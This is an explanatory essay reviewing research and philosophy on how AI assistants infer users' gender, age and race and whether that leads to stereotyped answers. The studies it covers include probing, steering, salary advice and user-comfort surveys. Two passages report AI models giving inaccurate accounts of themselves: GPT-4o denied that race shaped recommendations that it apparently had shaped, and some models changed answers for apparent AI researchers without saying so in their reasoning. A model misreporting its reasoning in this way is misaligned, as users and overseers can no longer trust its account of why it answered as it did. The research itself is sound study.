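An assistant sometimes needs to know a user's group. A medical question can have different answers for men and women, and someone might ask for an explanation suited to their age. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight language models that accept spoken questions could use such information when asked and ignore it otherwise. They count personalization by age or gender as wanted only if the user explicitly requests it, a strict standard that makes even an accurate guess unwelcome without a request.

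In the gender personalization tests, the models had to pick the answer suited to the speaker, such as a men's or a women's razor. In the stereotyping test, where the speaker's group was irrelevant, they chose between a continuation of a conversation that fit a stereotype and one that went against it. The models that personalized more for gender also tended to make more stereotyped choices. The pattern for age was similar but weaker. This evidence of a trade-off is only suggestive, because it comes from eight models and synthetic voices. The gender tests also mostly measure whether a model uses the speaker's gender at all, so a model that always uses it would do well on personalization and badly on stereotyping.

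Stating the speaker's group in text improved personalization but also increased stereotyping. Stereotyped choices rose by 20.1 percentage points for elderly speakers and 4.7 points for women, although the models had no instruction to use the label. Written transcripts produced similar results, so most of the stereotyping seems to come from the underlying language models.

Some models appeared fair because they failed to detect the speaker's group. Voxtral identified only 13 percent of elderly speakers as elderly, and it chose the stereotyped continuation for them about half the time, as an unbiased model would. When their age was given in text, it chose the stereotyped continuation 76 percent of the time. Qwen3-Omni identified 88 percent of elderly speakers from their voices and also made balanced choices, but a written label raised its stereotyped choices from 53 to 85 percent. A profile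 that begins "The user is a woman" adds the same kind of label to every conversation, even when it is irrelevant to the user's question.

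## Can an assistant tell who a user is, and does that change its answers?

An assistant might guess a user's group from their hobbies or phrasing and adapt its answer to that guess, or a topic associated with a group might change the answer directly, without any guess. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have examined models' internal states, asked models to guess users' groups, and compared the answers that different users receive.

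### Finding a guess inside a model

Neplenbroek and colleagues, who described the man interested in clothing design, built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user introduces themselves, with or without stating their group, and then sends six messages asking for advice. The messages mention foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some are neutral, such as bread, and others are stereotypically associated with an age, gender, race or social class, such as miso soup or going to the mall. The templates control everything else the user says, so the stereotyped items are the likely cause of any consistent change in the model's guess about the user.

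The three models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than current commercial assistants. To read their guesses, Neplenbroek and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something, here the user's group, from the numbers inside a model. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h. For each group, the probe has a list of weights of the same length, w. It multiplies the matching entries of the two lists, adds up the results and adds a constant, b:

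score for a group = w · h + b

The group with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Training and using the probe takes four steps:

1. Give the model an introduction in which the user may or may not state a group, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is".
2. Record the model's internal state at that point.
3. Adjust the probe's weights until it predicts the stated group, or "no information" if the user stated none. The language model itself doesn't change.
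4. Insert the same unfinished sentence at later points in the conversations and see what the probe predicts.

Stereotyped items strongly affected the probes' predictions when users gave no demographic information. With stereotypically Asian items, the probe for Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent of neutral ones. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. The effect was smaller when users stated their group, but it didn't always disappear. When users' interests didn't fit stereotypes of their stated gender, the probe for Llama predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time.

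Direct questions such as "What is my race?" revealed very little, since at most 2 percent of answers named the stereotyped group when users had not stated one. Indirect requests revealed more, as when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

A probe's prediction isn't quite the same as the model's guess, though. In neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma came to predict that the user was a child, although nothing the user said suggested it. The probes had learned only from introductions, so they may misread the internal states that arise later in a conversation. A probe can also pick up information in a model that doesn't affect its answers.

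### Changing the guess

Steering tests whether the information has an effect. It changes the model's internal state while the model is working, by adding a multiple, N, of the probe's weights for a chosen group:

new state = h + N × w

Suppose the internal state had only two numbers, (1, 2), and the probe's weights were (1, 0) for "man" and (0, 1) for "woman", with no constants. The scores are 1 for "man" and 2 for "woman", so the probe gives "woman" a 73 percent chance. Adding twice the weights for "man" changes the state to (3, 2), and now "man" has the 73 percent chance. If the model's answers change to match, the part of the state that the probe measures influences what the model writes.

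When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the group a user had stated, that group became the most likely ending for the unfinished sentence in more than 77 percent of conversations, despite the stereotyped items. The models' answers also mentioned the stated group more often. When N was set too high, an answer could contain little more than the group's name.

Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. So the method could help someone who has said that she is a woman, but not someone like Nell, who hasn't said so. Perhaps no single direction in the model's internal state corresponds to having no guess about a user.

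*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) removes a direction instead of adding one. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, with demographic cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration, teenage slang or playground games in only one of each pair. Both conversations ended with a request for five film recommendations. The cues significantly changed the recommendations in 31 of the 45 combinations of five models and nine groups. Cues for Black users and for children had a significant effect in every model, while cues for White users had no significant effect in any.

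Yan and colleagues then took the layers that carried the cue's effect and subtracted the internal state in the neutral conversation from the state in the matching conversation with cues. The size of the difference correlated with how much the recommendations changed, at up to 0.87, but the correlation was much weaker for groups whose cues had little effect.

Real users give several cues at once, as Nell does with her knitting and her Python. When Yan and colleagues combined cues for two groups, such as a race and a gender, the recommendations changed by 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the separate changes. For example, if each set of cues alone changed the recommendations by 10 units, both together would change them by about 12 to 14.

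To remove a cue's influence, they took the average difference between the paired states as a direction, d, scaled it to a length of 1, and subtracted whatever part of the internal state lay along it:

new state = h − (h · d) × d

This often suppressed the cue's influence at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. The models' general abilities barely declined. But removing one cue's influence without changing another's worked only for some models and attributes.

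The simulated users in both studies bring up a new cue in message after message, which few real people do. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested whether probes trained on such cues also work on more natural text. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two rates. Precision is the share of the guesses naming a group that are right, and recall is the share of the group's members that the guesses identify:

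F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural text. Probes trained on natural text scored at least 0.70 on it. The probes were scored against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the scores don't measure accuracy about real people. The natural text also included many prompts designed to get around safety rules, and only five of the 13 attributes were demographic. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's internal state after a real conversation is quite different from its state after an obvious hint.

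### Guessing from real histories

The best evidence about real users comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). For the study, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and stated their age, gender and country. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first removed messages in which users described themselves by age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then read each user's remaining messages and guessed who they were.

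| Group | Users | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 360 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Men | 697 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brazil | 205 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| India | 456 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Nigeria | 206 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
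| Pakistan | 190 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The overall scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. Yet the model recognised only half of the women, called 165 of the 360 men, and didn't identify a single user aged 45 or over. Both results are possible because each overall score is an average weighted by the number of users in each group. For gender, it is

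(360 × 0.61 + 697 × 0.84) / 1,057 = 0.76.

The high score for men counts nearly twice as much as the low score for women, because there were nearly twice as many men. The model was right about gender for 76 percent of users, while always guessing "man" would have been right for 66 percent. If half of the users had been women and the error rates for each gender had stayed the same, the model would have been right for about 70 percent. The oldest users made up only 6 percent of the sample, so identifying every one of them would have added only about 0.06 to the overall score for age.

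The guesses about gender do contain information. When the model guessed "woman" it was right 76 percent of the time, although only 34 percent of users were women. As with shrinkage, though, the errors fall mainly on people who aren't typical of their group. To find out who these people were, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations the model wrote with its guesses. The model tended to take technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and current interests as a sign of youth.

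A model's explanation may not give the real reason for its guess, but the errors fit this account. In one run, 124 guesses named a country outside the four in the study, and 113 of those were the United States or the United Kingdom. A model like this one might well make the same kind of mistake with Nell and take her for a man if she asked only about Python.

The high score for country is less surprising given that many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese and that the filter, which targeted self-descriptions, could leave in local details such as currencies.

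In the median case, the model settled on the right answer for gender and country after the first 5 percent of a user's messages, the smallest share tested. That could easily be 50 messages, since donors had written roughly a thousand each on average. For gender, an early correct answer doesn't necessarily show that the model inferred anything from the text, because a program that always guessed "man" would be right about every man from the first message. Among users whose gender the model eventually got right and kept right, it took longer with women, needing 37 percent of their history on average, compared with 21 percent for men.

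A single conversation reveals much less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, could guess seven attributes of a user from one conversation in PRISM, the dataset of people rating language models' responses. Scores were roughly the percentage of correct guesses. Kimi did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two attributes, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). It did slightly worse than that baseline on age, marital status, ethnicity and religion, and no better than random guessing on education.

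On gender, Kimi was right about 9 points more often than a constant guess after one conversation, and Llama about 10 points more often with a whole history. The difference was larger on age, where Llama was right about 12 points more often than a constant guess and Kimi 2 points less often. These comparisons are rough because the models, users and categories differ, but they suggest that a longer history helps more with some traits than with others.

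How readily a model guesses a user's demographics is weak evidence of what it can infer about them. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models to infer demographic attributes from neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, and GPT-5 almost always declined. When models did guess, they usually chose a man, and nearly always someone White, urban and well educated. Declining to guess doesn't show that a model is neutral, since the models in the template experiment rarely named a group even when their other answers relied on one.

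### Do the answers change?

Cues that researchers write into prompts can clearly change a model's answers. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The simulated users stated their race, mentioned things associated with a racial group, or wrote in a dialect. The researchers then looked up what share of the students or residents in each recommended place were of the user's race.

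Stating a race strongly affected the model's recommendations. Mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect made little difference. A user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is arguably asking the model to adapt, so mentions of associated things are a better test of implicit personalization. White users got much the same recommendations whatever they revealed, because the default recommendations already resembled theirs.

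When users asked whether their race had influenced the recommendations, the models' answers were unreliable. For Black users, the neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended were 12.5 percent Black on average when the request contained no sign of race. The average was 15.9 percent in cases where the model denied that race had played a part and 35.6 percent in cases where it admitted that race had. The model at least tended to deny the influence of race where its recommendations had changed less.

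Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 and other models from 2026 changed some answers slightly when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher. Claude hardly ever mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning. These effects concern recognised individuals, but they are another reason not to treat a model's own account as evidence that it ignored who was asking.

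Stored profiles can affect answers that have nothing to do with the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. One question asks how Kevin probably feels when he unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. Human annotators first removed questions whose answer might reasonably depend on the user's background. The models then answered with no user profile, with profiles of wealthy and well-connected users, and with profiles of users facing hardship.

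| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.6 | 54.1 | 54.2 |

Accuracy changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, usually for the worse. Six of the stronger models did better with advantaged profiles than with disadvantaged ones, but for some of them, adding any profile lowered accuracy more than the difference between profiles did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 10.8 points with an advantaged profile and a further 2.7 with a disadvantaged one, and 2.7 points is less than one of the test's 33 remaining questions. Phi-4-mini's half-point drop also counted as statistically significant.

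These profiles stated the users' circumstances, so the models did not have to infer them. The results are most relevant to systems that keep written notes about users. Fang and colleagues also trained two small models to ignore irrelevant profile details. This narrowed the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users but made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, which averaged 3.4 turns. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer didn't depend on who was asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered the questions.

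Kearney and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is the share of questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between two groups. They also measured bias, which is a difference that goes in the same direction across the questions. If a model advised women to see a doctor more often than men for half of the symptoms and less often for the other half, it would have high sensitivity and no bias.

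Sensitivity exceeded 50 percent for some groups and subjects. On medical questions, Llama's answers to Black and White users differed significantly in just under half of cases. The answers also showed consistent biases. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, and Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Both were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms. On legal questions, the two models tended to favour opposite groups, so a shared stereotype is unlikely to explain those differences.

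If there were no real differences, about 5 percent of questions would still pass the significance test by chance. The 50 percent found is far higher, but some features of the design probably raise it. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence matters most. They also placed the same conversations before every question, so one unusual set of conversations could affect many results. For yes-or-no questions, they measured the probability of each answer, so a change from 51 to 53 percent in the probability of "yes" could count as significant even though "yes" was already the more likely answer.

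### How large are the differences?

*Topics as Proxies* largely repeated this experiment with three other models, but recorded the answers they actually gave and added a second dataset of 26,521 conversations. Many group differences were again statistically significant, but they were small. When salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no subjects, at most about two answers in 50 differed between groups. The largest average salary gap Kearney and colleagues found was just over $400, so the effects in the two studies are fairly similar in size, though the papers differ in tone.

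Small differences can be highly significant when a study includes thousands of conversations. Suppose the recommended salaries have a standard deviation of $1,500 and there are 4,000 independent conversations from each of two groups. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

1,500 × √(2 / 4,000) ≈ $34.

Any gap above about $66 would then be significant at the 5 percent level. A gap of $342 would be about ten times the standard error but less than a quarter of the standard deviation. If the recommended salaries were normally distributed, a random member of the favoured group would get a higher one than a random member of the other group only 56 percent of the time.

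Individual conversations made a much bigger difference, moving the recommended salary by up to $20,000. That figure compares extremes, so it exaggerates the contrast with an average gap of $342. A fairer comparison uses the typical difference between two users, which *Topics as Proxies* gives for Gemma 3:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

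Belonging to different groups adds $25 to the typical difference in recommended salary between users who discussed the same topic, and $4 between users who discussed different topics. Discussing different topics adds between $173 and $194. But two users who share both a topic and a group still differ by nearly $1,500, so these broad categories leave most of the variation unexplained. The second dataset had 560 set opening questions instead of 22 broad topics. There, a statistical model that included topic, writing style and demographics accounted for 78 percent of the variation in Llama's recommended salaries. Topic was the strongest predictor, with conversations about luxury travel raising the recommendation and those about a tight budget or a job search lowering it.

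Some topics acted as proxies for age or region. Younger PRISM users were more likely to discuss looking for a job, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. People in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and for some reason conversations about pets made the models more likely to suggest seeing a doctor. Such differences in topic might also explain why the direction of a gap can differ between models. Kearney and colleagues, by contrast, found that older users got lower salary recommendations.

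Topic probably doesn't fully explain the gaps between groups. Adding it to the researchers' statistical models reduced the influence of demographic features by only about 15 percent. The rest could come from finer differences in subject matter or style, or from guesses about the user. Telling the model not to base advice on any characteristics of the user reduced the differences only for political questions. This would make sense if a chat about luxury hotels can affect a salary recommendation without the model inferring that the user is rich.

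### From one conversation to a long history

The studies with constructed cues find larger effects partly because their cues are stronger. Several mentions of stereotyped hobbies make a user's group clear, while a real conversation may contain no clear sign of it. Results also depend on the type of cue, even for the same group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found almost no average difference between Black and White users when the cues were names or real conversations, but often found a difference when the cues were dialect or explicit labels.

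The length of a user's history probably matters too, but none of these studies measured how answers change after a long, real history. Zaman and Garimella had long histories but tested only the model's guesses about users, while the two studies of salaries and medical advice tested answers within a single conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people using personalised models over time, but told its model not to speculate about them. It describes the effect of inferred traits as an important gap.

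## When do these inferences harm or wrong the user?

Researchers have found mostly small differences between the answers assistants give to different groups. But a wrong guess can make one user's answer much worse with little effect on the average, and users may object to an inference for reasons unrelated to the answer. If an assistant correctly guesses from Nell's knitting that she is a woman, she might still object that someone else found out, or that her sex was none of the assistant's business.

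### Worse answers and unwanted exposure

Material harm means the user gets worse advice or fewer options. If Nell gets the beginner's explanation, she may spend another half hour on the Python error. Missing options are harder to spot, because a user who never hears about a senior job or a distant university doesn't know that the assistant left it out. The severity of the harm also varies widely. An explanation that is too simple wastes a few minutes, while a wrong assumption about someone's age could injure them if they are asking about drug doses.

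More accurate guesses usually reduce material harm, though a company that correctly infers that a user is desperate for money could use that knowledge to sell them an expensive loan.

An inference can also harm a user by exposing something they wanted to keep private. Suppose Nell asks which cold remedies are safe during pregnancy, and the assistant records that she is pregnant. A week later, while she is sharing her screen with her manager, it suggests a question about maternity leave. This harms her because the record is true. The assistant also had good evidence about Nell herself, so exposure doesn't require a group average. A false guess can expose someone too. If a profile wrongly describes a user as gay in a country that punishes homosexuality, the people who read it may not know that it is wrong.

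### Which inferences do users accept?

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences from their own chat histories. They built a tool that uses a language model to extract facts from a person's messages and then infer things the person never stated. Each participant rated about twelve inferences. Participants picked half themselves, and the tool added others it had scored as especially sensitive.

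Participants were more curious than distressed, and their comfort averaged 4 out of 5 across 215 inferences. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were uncomfortable with roughly two-thirds of the inferences they rated as inaccurate (22 of about 34), compared with 9 percent of those they rated as accurate (15 of 166).

The accurate but unwelcome inferences concerned topics such as gender identity, emotional struggles and unpublished research. Many of the inaccurate ones were based on too little evidence. When one participant pasted in a job advert, the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that participant. It treated another participant's single request as a habit. People also objected to some accurate inferences only because they couldn't see why the system needed the information.

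Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (1.7 on average) than with intrusive inferences they expected (3.2). A guess about Nell's sex could easily surprise her, since she mentioned knitting to get help with a pattern. One participant found visible recommendations less intrusive than an unseen change in how ChatGPT talks to its user, which is what implicit personalization involves.

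Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.8 for the AI company using it to improve later conversations, 2.6 for advertisers using it, and 2.3 for outside tools acting on it for the user. Some participants feared that advertisers would exploit health problems or other weaknesses.

These results come from a small group that was mostly young and familiar with AI. The tool made the inferences, and ChatGPT may not make the same ones. The inferences also had no consequences for participants, and people might be less relaxed about an inference that had led to a worse answer. Monteiro and colleagues didn't separate inferences based on group averages from those based on evidence about the individual, so the study can't show whether people mind the first kind more.

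### When is it better to ask?

An assistant can avoid many errors by asking, but every question takes the user's time. A simple rule compares the two costs. Infer without asking only if

chance of error × cost of error < cost of asking.

Suppose the assistant's guesses are right 65 percent of the time and a question costs the user 1 unit of annoyance. If an error costs 2, guessing costs 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 on average, so guessing is better. If an error costs 10, guessing costs 3.5 and asking is better. The accuracy at which the two are equal is

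1 − (cost of asking / cost of error),

which is 50 percent when an error costs 2 and 90 percent when it costs 10. (The rule assumes that the user's answer settles the matter, which isn't always true.)

This rule compares only average losses. Suppose a question causes each user a loss of 1 unit, a wrong guess causes a loss of 2, and the guess is wrong for 35 of 100 users. The total loss is 70 units from guessing and 100 from asking, so the rule favours guessing. But those 35 users bear the whole loss, and each loses twice what they would have lost by being asked. When the guess is a group average, they are the people who don't fit it, and they bear this loss so that more typical users can skip a question.

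Repetition makes the split worse. If the assistant makes the same guess about each user in ten conversations, the same 35 people lose 20 units each and the rest lose nothing. If it were wrong just as often but at random, the total loss would be the same, but each user would lose about 7 units on average, and only about three in 100,000 would lose 20.

Asking also becomes more worthwhile the more often the assistant can use the answer. If it asks once and remembers, the total burden on the user is still 1 after ten conversations, whereas the average burden from guessing has risen from 0.7 to 7. Asking is already less of a burden by the second conversation. This favours asking about lasting facts about the user, such as how much Python Nell knows, and guessing about things that matter only once.

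*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* tested how much a few questions can improve a system's answers, using simulated users with reasoning problems from four areas. For each problem, users could have any of 15 preferences, such as tone or the use of examples. Most cared about only two to four of them, and the system could ask about five. A generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

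| Type of problem | Average user's preferences, no questions | Five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| Mathematical | 74.3 | 80.1 |
| Commonsense | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Social | 82.1 | 87.3 |

The developer needs little compute to ask these questions. The system has only about 12,000 parameters, and it beat an 8-billion-parameter language model that had learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. It is less clear that the questions are worth the user's time, since each one gained about a point on average. Most of the benefit had already come from knowing what people generally want from an answer to that kind of problem. A question about a preference that is clearly in doubt, such as whether Nell wants the technical version, could help far more than one chosen from a list of things she mostly doesn't care about.

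Choosing questions based on earlier answers saved about one question per user compared with choosing at random. In one example, a user strongly rejected a conversational tone, so the system next asked about formal definitions and found all three of the user's preferences. The language model asked its usual sequence of questions and found none.

Badly chosen questions can make answers worse. The paper cites an earlier evaluation in which 29 percent of leading models' attempts to learn users' preferences produced answers that fit the user less well than a generic one. Real people also contradict themselves and change their minds more than simulated users do. Asking doesn't eliminate the use of averages either, and the paper warns that the correlations its system uses to fill the remaining gaps could carry social biases. Still, the PRISM-X participants preferred to give their own input, which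 suggests that people are willing to be asked.

### The right to be treated as an individual

Under the infer-or-ask rule, a correct guess has no downside. Many philosophers disagree, often because they think people have a right to be treated as individuals. It is hard to say what that right requires, since almost every judgement about a person relies on some generalisation.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that treating people as individuals rules out using statistics about them. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote his 2011 definition, that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to us, statistical or not. Using a group average can then be part of treating someone as an individual, and ignoring a relevant one can be a failure to do so. An assistant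 doesn't wrong Nell by relying on a base rate when it has no other information, but it does wrong her if it has read about her ten years of Python and still relies on the base rate.

Benjamin Eidelson, an American legal scholar, objects that this reduces the right to a general duty to be careful with evidence. A doctor who misreads a blood test has been careless too, but the patient would hardly complain of not being seen as an individual. Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* ties individuality to autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life and character through choices. To respect a person's autonomy, anyone who judges them must give reasonable weight to evidence of their choices when it is relevant and reasonably available. Anyone who predicts what the person will do must also leave room for them to choose otherwise.

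In his example, an employer rejects an applicant for a criminal record despite obvious signs of rehabilitation. The record is accurate and concerns only this applicant, but the employer ignores the effort the applicant has since made to change.

Eidelson does not object to statistical evidence in itself. He thinks even an inference from race conflicts with respect for someone's individuality only when it crowds out evidence of their own choices. He adds that ignoring race can also be disrespectful. For example, if bias has distorted some of the information in a college application, an admissions officer who disregards race may misjudge the applicant's character.

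Nell chose her career but not her sex, so a profile that keeps "woman" and drops "has programmed for ten years" clearly fails on Eidelson's account. The case is harder in her first conversation, before she has mentioned her job. An employer with a thousand applications can't interview everyone, but an assistant can ask about her experience in one line. If evidence counts as reasonably available whenever a system could ask for it, the account requires more of assistants than of employers. But users wouldn't tolerate an assistant that questioned them about everything, so what counts as reasonable must depend partly on how burdensome the question is and how much harm a wrong inference would do.

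Munch and Knudsen think that Eidelson's account also fails. Wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy without denying their individuality, so violating autonomy can't be the same as failing to treat someone as an individual. They propose that treating people as individuals means recognising them as agents, whose own beliefs, desires and intentions explain what they do. "She wants simple explanations because she is a woman" explains her preference by her sex instead. Their account seems to fit the complaint about Nell's profile best, though it also doesn't settle how hard an assistant has to look for evidence of what she wants.

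### Adding to an earlier injustice

Another argument is that an accurate average can be objectionable because injustice made it accurate. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways injustice gets into data. If biased managers give women worse reviews than their work deserves, the data are wrong, and correcting them helps. If unfair school funding leaves children in poor areas with fewer skills, data about their skills may be accurate, and making the data more accurate will not remove the injustice.

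Hellman says people compound an injustice when they use it, or its direct effects, as a reason for an action that makes the harm worse. She imagines Amy, a victim of domestic abuse, who is more likely than other women to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges Amy more is right about her risk, but it adds a financial burden to the harm of the abuse. An employer who rejects an applicant for poor skills also compounds an injustice if those poor skills result from an unfairly funded school.

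Replacing one proxy with another may not help. A lender might stop using income because discrimination at work has lowered some applicants' pay, and use credit history, health and marital status instead. But the same discrimination may have affected all three.

Hellman claims that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, but one that other reasons can outweigh. She thinks this reason should stop the insurer from charging Amy more. In hiring, it may justify no more than choosing an applicant who is slightly less qualified. She also recognises that an insurer acting alone would lose customers to its competitors, so changing the practice may require a law.

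The argument applies to some of an assistant's inferences much better than to others. Suppose a woman asks what salary to request, and the assistant suggests a lower figure because women in her field earn less. The prediction may be accurate, but if discrimination caused part of the difference, the advice passes it on to her. By contrast, if someone had few chances to learn programming and now needs a simple explanation of a Python error, giving her one doesn't add to her disadvantage, though never moving on to anything harder could.

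Lippert-Rasmussen has written two articles in reply to Hellman's principle that we have a duty not to compound injustice. According to Aarhus University's summaries, *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* finds several problems that call for changes to her formulation, and *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that the principle gets some of its appeal from a different duty that is easily confused with it.

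Hellman herself asks whether people should avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice, as they perhaps should if a parole board shouldn't hold it against a prisoner that his father and brother are also in prison. She leaves this question open. She also acknowledges that a decision-maker rarely knows what caused a correlation. She answers that a good reason to suspect injustice is enough, and that the objection to using the correlation weakens as the suspicion does. But developers often don't know which correlations a language model is using, so they may have nothing specific to suspect.

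### How much evidence does a belief need?

On the most demanding view, a belief about a person can wrong them, whatever the believer then does. Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, imagines a social club where male guests and staff all wear tuxedos. One evening there are 500 guests, five of them black, and 50 staff, all of them black. A member sees a black man standing to one side and concludes that he works there. Of the 55 black people present, 50 are staff, so the chance that she is right is 91 percent. Most people would believe that it will rain tomorrow on evidence that strong, but her belief about the man seems to wrong him.

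Evidentialism is a standard view on which only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. On this view, the member's belief would be both justified and morally wrong. Basu avoids this conflict by holding that a belief needs more evidence when more is at stake. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is good enough for a diner who dislikes them, but not for one with a deadly allergy. Moral encroachment is the view that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence needed in the same way.

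The example of the allergy works much like the infer-or-ask rule, in which a costlier error raised the required accuracy from 50 to 90 percent. Basu goes further. She argues that some beliefs risk wronging a person as well as being wrong, and that someone takes this risk simply by believing. One way to put this into the rule, though Basu doesn't, is to add a cost W that the user bears even when the guess is correct:

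(chance of error × cost of error) + W < cost of asking.

If W is larger than the burden of asking, no level of accuracy can justify the guess. This fits Basu's observation that the unease about the club remains even when the probability rises.

*A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu, 2020) separates the claim that morality affects how much evidence a belief needs from the claim that a belief can itself wrong someone. One can accept the second without the first, and say that a belief is well supported but still insults the person it is about. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu defends the second claim even for true beliefs. On this view, a waiter who believes, because of a customer's race, that the customer will tip badly wrongs the customer even if the tip is bad.

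In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner replies that evidentialism can explain what is wrong with such beliefs without changing the standard of evidence. The incident behind Basu's example suggests how. At a party the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting at his Washington club, a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin told her to find one of them. She had apparently relied on the club's racial make-up and overlooked his clothes. According to Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), Gardiner holds that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack support or involve mistakes in statistical reasoning, not because they are immoral.

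The tuxedos in Basu's imagined club remove the evidence that the woman at Franklin's party overlooked, so the imagined case is harder for Gardiner than the real one. Gardiner answers partly that we can't judge such a belief without considering what else the person understands. The thought that a woman in an office is probably an administrative assistant might be innocent in someone who knows why the firm has hired so few women for other jobs, but it is more troubling in someone who thinks women are suited to nothing else.

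Both sides can criticise Nell's profile for recording "the user is a woman" as fact when the evidence supports at most "probably". They would disagree about a guess that really was 91 percent likely to be right, especially if it was about her race or sex.

Basu's and Eidelson's arguments don't apply straightforwardly to software because they concern how people regard one another, and a language model may have no attitude towards Nell that could insult her. In that case, she would do better to direct her complaint at the company, which chose to guess and store her sex when it could have asked what she wanted. Hellman's argument needs less adjustment because it depends on a decision's effects and the reasons for it.

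### What have courts decided?

Courts have considered accurate averages too, mostly in disputes about money. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, describes the leading American case, *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*. The department made women pay more into their pensions than men because women live longer on average and so would collect more. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that this broke federal employment law. It held that even "a true generalization about the class" does not justify disadvantaging an individual whom it doesn't fit.

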